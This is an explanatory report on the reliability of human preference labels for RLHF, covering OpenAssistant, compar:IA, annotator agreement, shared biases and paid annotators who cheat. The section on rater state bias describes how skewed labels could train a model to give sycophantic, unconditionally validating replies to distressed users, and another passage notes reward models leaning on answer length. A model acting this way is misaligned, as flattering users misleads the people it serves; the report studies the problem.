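The project trained models in the same stages as InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning on the volunteers' conversations usually raised scores on standard language tests slightly. Falcon-40B's score, for example, rose from 72.29 to 74.04, although Pythia-12B's fell from 60.33 to 60.28. The effect of the rankings is harder to see. The table compares two versions of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and includes ChatGPT's scores where Kilcher and colleagues report them.

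| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language tests (average) | 68.03 | 68.51 | – |
| Contests judged by a language model (Elo rating) | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

A lead of 89 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about five contests in eight, so the AI judge clearly preferred the RLHF model's answers. But the RLHF model was worse at programming, and the other two differences were small. OpenAI had reported much more uniform gains from RLHF.

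Kilcher and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from what people ranked. OpenAI's contractors compared answers written by the company's own fine-tuned model, while OpenAssistant trained its reward models on rankings of replies written by volunteers. A reward model trained this way learns what distinguishes a good human reply from a poor one. But during reinforcement learning it scores a language model's replies, which can have faults that human writing rarely has. Lambert's advice to compare answers from the model in training, or a closely related one, is consistent with this explanation.

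The explanation is plausible, but Kilcher and colleagues had not yet tested it, which they planned to do by collecting rankings of their own model's answers. Careless rankings or poorly chosen training settings could also have produced mixed results, and comparing two models cannot separate these causes.

The rankings were also used to filter training data. A Falcon model trained only on the top-ranked conversations reached an Elo rating of 1192, above ChatGPT's 1110. A second Falcon model, trained on OpenAssistant data mixed with other datasets, had an Elo rating of only 1053 but scored higher on OpenAI Evals, at 0.44 against the first model's 0.26. Neither model was trained on unfiltered OpenAssistant conversations alone, so it isn't clear how much the rankings helped.

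### Why the project ended

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to *4th November 2023* (Willison, 2023), the organisers considered the project a success because other teams were training on its data, but they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

Some supporters were unhappy with how the organisers had handled the project's ending. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a post on the project's GitHub page, JuliaBonita blamed weak leadership and poor communication. Someone replied on behalf of the team that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. According to another GitHub post, many contributors had also lost interest and left.

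The data fit that account. The site collected 161,443 messages in about three months before the first release, but only about 47,000 more in the following seven months. The final release had 208,584 messages, 13,854 finished trees, 3,089 halted trees and 1,708 trees abandoned as low-grade.

Kilcher told the podcast that the data was the project's main success, since by then anyone could train a model. Researchers and companies have continued to use it. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) analysed 22,079 of its English prompts, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* downloads the first release and converts its trees into conversations for training. Both use what the volunteers wrote, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the rankings.

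### Later volunteer projects

The multilingual project behind *Aya Dataset* (2024) also relied on volunteers reviewing one another and showed their average ratings on a leaderboard, but it collected prompts and answers instead of preferences. One contributor, who seems to have misunderstood the task, submitted 3,684 entries in three languages in the wrong format, using a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Such mistakes by a hard-working volunteer can do more damage than deliberate trolling. On a smaller scale, Hugging Face and the company Argilla ran a community project that produced 10,000 preference pairs for image generators, according to SourcePulse's *data-is-better-together by huggingface*.

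Other recent open datasets rely on recruited annotators. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, whom a vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair of model-written answers. Depending on the subject, they needed a relevant degree, job experience or fluency in the language. Lambert lists the difference between volunteers' and professionals' preferences as an open question.

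The largest of the recent unpaid efforts described here is compar:IA, a French government website that opened in October 2024. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Since November 2025, the team has been adapting the site to other languages, beginning with Danish.

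compar:IA avoids two of OpenAssistant's difficulties. People judge answers that models wrote, although these come from 104 different models and not necessarily from the one a team wants to train. And the French state pays for the site, so it doesn't depend on founders' spare time.

The site has not adopted OpenAssistant's system of mutual review. Visitors need no account, and as of January 2026 there were no points, rankings or badges. This removes the temptation to farm points, but the lack of accounts means that the organisers know very little about who is voting. They store only short-term session IDs, so they would struggle to notice a heavy user who keeps returning or somebody rigging the vote. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may vote without reading both answers, and that they cannot correct for an unrepresentative audience. Schools are a large part of that audience.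 The organisers expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme, and pupils who vote as part of a lesson are a different kind of volunteer from people who joined OpenAssistant to build a rival to ChatGPT.

The votes are free to download, but the licences of proprietary models and some open-weight ones forbid training on their answers. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had asked for access to the data. Eight of the 25 who replied mostly used it to train models.

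## How reliable are crowd preferences when everyone is honest?

When two honest people compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they agree about 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Careless or dishonest annotators are harder to spot because honest ones also disagree this often.

### How often people agree

The clearest evidence on honest disagreement comes from researchers who labelled data for their own projects, because they had good reason to be careful. In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), researchers choosing the best of four passages agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed less often with the contractors they had hired through Scale AI, 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

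In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), researchers and hired contractors compared pairs of summaries. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the contractors 77%, a difference within the margins of error. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It rose to about 95% when they discussed the pair first, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from details one person had missed or weighed differently, though people who discuss a comparison may also defer to each other.

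Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom when it collected HH-RLHF, letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It selected workers by how well they wrote. The researchers agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time.

Newer figures fall in a similar range. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts.

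### Correcting for chance

Raw percentages are misleading because some agreement happens by luck, and the amount of luck depends on the task. Cohen's kappa (κ), a common correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two options that annotators use equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% gives a κ of 0.46. With four such options, chance agreement is 25%, so 60% gives 0.47. The researchers in 2019 therefore agreed about as well as those in 2020, although their raw agreement rates were very different.

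| Source | Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with contractors (summaries) | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
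| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts with each other | 2 | 71% | 0.43 |

The last κ is the published figure. The others follow from the formula if annotators used every option equally often.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically when one answer dominates. Two annotators who checked material for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they know about a user, agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Because nearly all their answers were the same, chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and κ was −0.010. Their agreement on the usual case left it unclear whether they could agree on the exceptions. *SpecEval* (2025) had the same problem when annotators judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, because most did.

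Agreement also varies by subject. Among the experts who judged research reports, κ was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. Published figures also depend on how much the data was cleaned first. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor's quality checks, which included at least two human reviews of each annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890, on a version of κ that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. A small team that buys unreviewed crowd labels should expect agreement closer to 0.465.

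Honest disagreement on this scale makes cheats hard to recognise. Suppose honest annotators agree 73% of the time, and a developer compares each annotator with an honest colleague on 20 shared pairs and rejects anyone who matches on fewer than 13. About 14% of honest annotators would fail, and about 13% of people clicking at random would pass. With 100 shared pairs and a cut-off of 62, both error rates drop to about 1% or less, but the developer has to pay for the extra labels.

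### Asking the same person twice

If people disagree because their tastes differ, each person should still make the same choice when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

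With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The result is still striking because people agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other, although the tasks were different.

A retest rate of 68% is consistent with people having a preference. Someone who picks one answer 80% of the time would make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The Bradley-Terry model can handle this inconsistency because it treats each choice as probabilistic. A label becomes worthless only when the person has no preference or when something irrelevant determines their choice.

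### Are some preferences made up on the spot?

Drawing on sixty years of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions without having an opinion, or form a preference only when asked. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people's answers to political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions. They apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Later psychologists found that people often build a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind.

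Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to RLHF by sorting responses into four types. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is formed on the spot, so it carries some information but may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a misunderstood task or an unread answer. Reward models are supposed to learn only from the fourth type, genuine preferences.

A developer can check whether a person has a genuine preference by repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, or asking about several related cases. Someone with a genuine preference should respond consistently. These tests would not catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because that person would also respond consistently.

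Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

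These examples show that people sometimes give meaningless scores, but not how often, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency. In their broader estimate, scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts, or 20%. Only 65 of those pairs involved the same answer, so many of the gaps may reflect real differences between answers. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gave a rate of 55%, so the true figure is very uncertain.

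In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered different only in wording. About 17% of the time, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

Two of these pairs show why the type of inconsistency matters. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, but the averages were 80 and 65. Adding annotators would average out the first kind of inconsistency but only give a more precise measurement of the second. Three pairs are limited evidence for a general conclusion, though, and a single researcher decided which requests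 were equivalent.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators know what they have chosen. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice on a new page. On some trials, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice the switch in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

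The page did not show the two answers side by side, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text. They could have forgotten a choice without having made it arbitrarily, and some of their explanations still matched the original choice. The experiment is better evidence against relying on written justifications, which some projects collect as a sign of careful work.

### Does filtering remove error or unusual views?

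An obvious remedy for inconsistent labels is to drop the annotators who supply them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards treating requests as less harmful.

Their appendix supports a weaker claim. The researchers split the annotators at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and the 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings. Removing either half would shift the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points. To count flipped verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view. Removing the less consistent half from the draw changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and removing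 the more consistent half changed it on 11.

The researchers' measure of inconsistency has a larger problem. PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers took the spread of each person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the spread expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone might rate five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are innocent and others are not. They might give the same ratings a month later, but would look less consistent than someone who rates every privacy request at 90.

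The less consistent annotators tended to rate requests as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter also removes the legitimate opinion that few requests are dangerous.

But some of that correlation could come from error. A person who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, which looks permissive if careful people rate most prompts higher. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic traits and political views barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter does not appear to single out a social group. The data can't show how much of what the filter removes is error rather than opinion. Repeating prompts would help separate the two, and the researchers recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items.

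Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether filtering produces a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had tried a related filter, leaving out workers with poorer agreement, and found that it did not help. Keeping even the labels that annotators had marked as low-confidence worked better than discarding them. But their contractors had already passed a screening stage, so these results may not apply to an open crowd.

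### Biases that honest people share

Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that annotators share. For example, people may favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or agree with the user, which are biases that often come up in discussions of RLHF.

Wu provides an indirect measure of the first. In reward models trained on HH-RLHF, an answer's score had a correlation of 0.16 with its length. That is a weak relationship, and some of it may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, which removed all information about people's preferences, the correlation rose to 0.39. Annotators' tastes can't explain that increase. Reward models apparently rely more on length when the labels are uninformative, so a model's higher scores for long answers are poor evidence that its annotators preferred them.

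The evidence on confidence is more anecdotal. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A link makes an answer look well supported, and workers could have tested it in seconds. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking and did not count how often workers preferred answers with broken links.

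Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an earlier analysis of human preference data which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views, but they don't give the size of the effect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 5.9% of annotators' written explanations for their choices mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to flattery. NVIDIA's researchers took this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked. They may be right, but the figures rely on annotators' own accounts of their reasons. Few people would write that they chose an answer because it was flattering, and Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had not made.

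### Could working conditions change the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another shared bias, which they call rater state bias. They suggest that people who work under sustained strain, or who spend long periods reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on their labels would then learn to give such answers, particularly to users in distress.

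Even a small bias in the labels would be enough to matter. Suppose that 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A pair that would otherwise split 50–50 then splits 53–47, however many labels the developer collects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the comforting answer a score advantage of 0.12. With a drift penalty (β) of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by 3.3, compared with training on unbiased labels.

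Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

All of these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has tested the hypothesis on RLHF annotators. The evidence that this kind of work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and a pilot study but report no results. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing it would require individual work histories, which AI companies and their vendors hold.

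In an older check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches of work. Their contractors' preferences stayed roughly constant over time, but this result may not hold for tasks other than summarisation, and the check would not have detected a bias that was there from the start.

### When does disagreement count as error?

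An agreement rate of 63% may mean that annotators did poor work or that they accurately reflected a divided public. Coyne argues that the correct interpretation depends on which of his three roles the annotators have. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views.

| What annotators are for | Is disagreement a warning sign? | What the reward model should learn from |
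|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Yes | Usually a single verdict |
| Giving evidence about facts | Yes | Usually a single verdict |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | Not in itself | The share of people on each side |
| Exercising authority as the public's representatives | Not in itself | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne puts Stiennon and colleagues' project in the first row, alongside InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, so their contractors' 77% agreement with them is a fair measure of success. Anthropic's workers were closer to giving evidence, since they used their own ideas of what was helpful. A worker can be mistaken about whether a link works, but when the question is which of two sound answers people find more helpful, the researchers' opinion is no more correct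 than the workers', and 63% agreement between them does not show that either group judged badly.

A single comparison can raise several of these questions. Coyne's examples include whether a medication dose is correct, whether a phrase is offensive, whether the tone should be excited or neutral, and whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. He recommends collecting a separate label for each quality and handling each according to its purpose. He also suspects that vague instructions such as OpenAI's cause some of the disagreement.

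Whether a developer may drop the permissive half of the PluriHarms annotators depends on the same distinction. A company that wants to apply its own, stricter view of harm can drop them, but someone estimating what the public considers harmful would first need evidence that those annotators were careless.

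## How do paid annotators cheat, and how common is it?

Paid annotators can cheat by clicking at random, having a chatbot do the work, holding several accounts, working under someone else's name, or deliberately choosing the worse answer. Journalists have found examples of each, but their frequency is much harder to establish. In the best measurement so far, workers on a reputable platform used ChatGPT for 1% of their submissions. In a smaller study of another platform, more than 80% of participants were suspected of using a chatbot. Neither study measured preference labelling separately.

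### What annotators gain by cheating

Annotators who are paid per comparison can earn more by clicking at random. If a comparison pays $1 and takes four minutes to judge properly, a careful annotator earns $15 an hour. One who clicks at random after 30 seconds earns $120 an hour, as long as there are enough tasks and nobody notices. About half of the random clicks will match a careful annotator's choice, and the rest will look like honest disagreement. Hourly pay removes this incentive, although a strict time limit per task can still push people to skim.

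Chatbots are most useful to annotators who have to write something. Many jobs require a justification, a model answer or a list of criteria as well as a choice between answers, and a chatbot can draft any of these in seconds. It can also hide weak English or a lack of expertise. For a choice alone, guessing is quicker, so a chatbot would appeal mainly to someone who can't judge the material and is worried about failing a quality check. When annotators use a chatbot, the buyer unknowingly pays a dollar for AI feedback that would have cost less than a cent. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, their labels will tend to agree, which the buyer could mistake for quality.

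A second account lets an annotator keep working after a ban or exceed a project's limit on tasks per person. This can undo the benefit of collecting several labels per comparison. If one person supplies two of the three labels for each comparison and gives the same answer both times, that person decides every result, and the majority vote is no more accurate than a single label.

People buy or rent accounts mainly to get better-paid work, because some annotation companies pay according to the worker's country. They may still work conscientiously, since poor work can get the account suspended. But whoever buys the data no longer knows who supplied the labels, and any country, native language or qualification on the profile may be someone else's.

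Annotators who deliberately choose the worse answer earn nothing extra and save no time, because they have to read both answers to know which is worse. Their motive is more likely to be resentment or opposition to AI. Each of these saboteurs does twice as much harm to the labels as someone who clicks at random. In the earlier example, 54 random clicks produced 27 wrong labels, but saboteurs would need only 27 clicks to produce as many. Saboteurs try to make the model worse in general, while people who poison data target a particular behaviour.

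### What donated chat histories reveal

Most estimates of chatbot use rely on workers' own admissions or on software meant to detect AI-written text. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. These participants also shared their Prolific records, which showed which chats had taken place during a study. A language model classified those chats, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 100 submissions (κ = 0.76).

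The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers used ChatGPT for 7,100 of them, or 1%, and the rate did not rise detectably over the period. The researchers counted any visible contribution from ChatGPT to a response, even when the study allowed it, so some of these workers broke no rule.

Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT at least once, but only 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even those 21 used it for only 5 or 6% of their submissions.

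Workers also used ChatGPT for tasks other than writing. About 53% of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the kind of response a preference label requires. 55% included help with something subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, so some workers evidently ask ChatGPT for the opinions they are paid to give.

Participants who used AI ran little risk of losing payment. The people running the studies approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and all 60 were approved for payment.

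The true rate on Prolific could be higher than 1%, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. Heavy cheats may also have declined to take part, since only 425 of the 767 people who had donated chat histories for an earlier study later shared their Prolific records. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much overall as those who agreed, but they may have used it differently at work. The true rate could also be lower than 1%, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than other workers do.

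A bigger uncertainty is whether the figure applies to RLHF projects, where an annotator may repeat one kind of task for weeks. ChatGPT use was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and the researchers excluded submissions that took more than two hours. ChatGPT use may therefore be more common in long annotation jobs.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked one group directly, and 11% said they had used AI to help with a study at some point. The others answered a more discreet question, reporting only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some of the lists included a statement about using AI, which raised the average count by 0.14. This implies that 14% had used AI.

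Both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories, partly because the donors were regular ChatGPT users who had made about 1,750 submissions each and so had many opportunities to cheat. But 63% of the survey respondents also used ChatGPT at least weekly, so self-reports probably miss a lot of occasional use. The discreet and direct questions gave similar results, so forgetfulness may explain more of this underreporting than embarrassment does.

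### Why other estimates are higher

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West) gave a much higher estimate, that 33–46% of workers on one task had used language models. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowd platform, $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people.

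General-purpose detectors worked badly on such texts. One recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used the original abstracts and summaries from an earlier run of the same task as human examples, and ChatGPT's output as synthetic ones. The classifier was right on 99% of test summaries. The final estimate depended on how much certainty the researchers required. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, but only 15 at least a 98% chance.

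A script that recorded typing and pasting provided a partial check on the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They pasted text into the other 41, but this alone proved little because they often copied it from the original abstract. However, 13 of those 41 had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of the 13 as synthetic, as one would expect if the pasted text came from a chatbot.

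Neither the method nor the figure applies to preference labels. Someone who clicks "A" leaves no text for a classifier to examine and has no need to paste anything. Summarising a medical abstract is also laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which is one reason Veselovsky and colleagues chose it. They said it was unclear whether their result applied to tasks less suited to language models. The sample was also small, with margins of error that ran from 20% for the stricter estimate to 61% for the looser one.

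Cheating may depend as much on the platform as on the task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. Based on the written answers and records of typing and pasting, they suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. All participants had approval rates above 98% for past work, so a good record gave buyers little protection.

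Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and Mechanical Turk had problems with careless work long before chatbots. But detection errors alone probably don't explain such a large difference between two groups doing the same survey for the same pay. The 1% figure may not apply to labels bought on a cheaper or less selective platform than Prolific.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. That 44% is a share of researchers, and the share of affected answers could be far smaller. Researchers who had run into the problem may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

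Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, the share was 60%. They may have run more studies or been better at recognising the signs. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each of which 28 of the 44 mentioned. In nine cases, workers volunteered that they had used AI.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions. After finding suspect answers, 25 excluded them, but six kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents also admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had no instruction against it.

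### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

News investigations describe kinds of cheating that chat histories do not show. But journalists look for wrongdoing, so we can't use their cases to estimate how common cheating is.

One large case involves Scale AI, which helped to staff InstructGPT's labelling. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists to help train Google's AI systems. According to the documents, contributors submitted large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

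A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody checked whether people had the degrees that clients required. The manager also said that the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the project. According to former contractors, many spammers got paid because it was almost impossible to catch them all. Some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

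A Scale spokesperson said the report was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed the company had safeguards to remove spam before any work reached customers.

Scale's filters could have removed most of the spam even if there was a lot of it on the platform. Finding out how much reached Google would require examining the delivered data, and finding out whether it did any harm would require comparing models trained with and without that spam. Inc. did not claim to have done either. The magazine wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). The spam described in the documents was also mainly written material, so the case is weak evidence about preference labels.

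### A market in accounts

AlgorithmWatch's undercover investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people selling annotators' accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. These included accounts on Outlier, a Scale platform for training chatbots, on competitors such as CrowdGen, and on Prolific. A man in one WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members said he obtained ten false accounts a day.

Outlier pays workers the customary rate in their country, which gives someone in Kenya or India a strong reason to work through a European or North American account. Some workers buy the account outright, while others give a share of their pay to the owner, who does none of the work.

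The reporters tried to buy an account under a false name. The account supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid the first two sums, refused the third and never received the account. At least some sellers in this market therefore defraud people looking for work.

The reporters then posed as an account owner who would let a worker keep 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya, where Outlier's sister company Remotasks had closed in March 2024, discussed the offer. One said that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%, and claimed that good work kept an account open. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These people were trying to win business and may have exaggerated, although some sent images of their work as proof.

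Outlier would not say directly whether it could be sure that the person who signed up was the person doing the work. It replied that it requires every contributor to pass an identity check before starting, monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, and investigates suspicious accounts.

A separate Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, which suggests that the market is large. But the number of groups is a poor measure of how many working accounts are sold, since some sellers don't have an account to provide. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The leading annotation companies forbid reselling accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

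Workers can also get round location restrictions without buying an account. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, describes Nigerian freelancers who hid their location to work on Outlier. After TikTok creators published guides to doing this, so many new accounts appeared that the company began demanding government identity documents. Ukoh says, without giving a source for the number, that this froze thousands of accounts, including those of people who had been working quietly for months. The new checks removed people because of their location, regardless of the quality of their labels.

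### Contractors on OpenAI projects

A more recent case involves people who help improve ChatGPT. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. Tasks on one project include reading real users' conversations and rating ChatGPT's replies, for example on whether they are too sycophantic.

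Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Two of the contractors worked for the recruiter Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an excerpt of the article in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

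Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", but that it might not make much difference because hundreds of other people were rating the same material. A search for AI-written text would miss this kind of cheating. Cox does not link the admission to a particular company, so it isn't evidence that anyone sabotaged ChatGPT.

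The dismissals show that Mercor or its competitors catch some people, but not how many go undetected. A rise in dismissals could mean more cheating or better detection. Cox also did not trace any false label to a change in a model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) similarly notes that Cox's report does not prove that OpenAI's systems suffered "model collapse", the deterioration that can follow when developers train models on AI-written text.

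### Working conditions and mistaken bans

Some bad labels come from working conditions that would make it hard for anyone to be careful. In the survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. This time is usually unpaid, and 86% of respondents were concerned about meeting their financial responsibilities. People in this position have good reason to rush through as many tasks as they can when work arrives.

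The workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics. An annotator who doesn't know how reviewers score the work can't tell whether extra care will be rewarded or seen as slowness. The survey also found that 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, which may cause resentment, but it did not ask whether this belief affected their work.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) shows how job insecurity can exhaust annotators. Katya, a pseudonym, had lost her content-marketing work to AI, and had to pass a background check and install monitoring software to join Mercor. Her first project stopped after two days, and a manager cancelled it a few days later without warning. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this work too, she rated chatbot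 conversations until she could no longer stay awake. Nobody accused her of cheating, but labels from the end of such a shift are likely to contain more mistakes.

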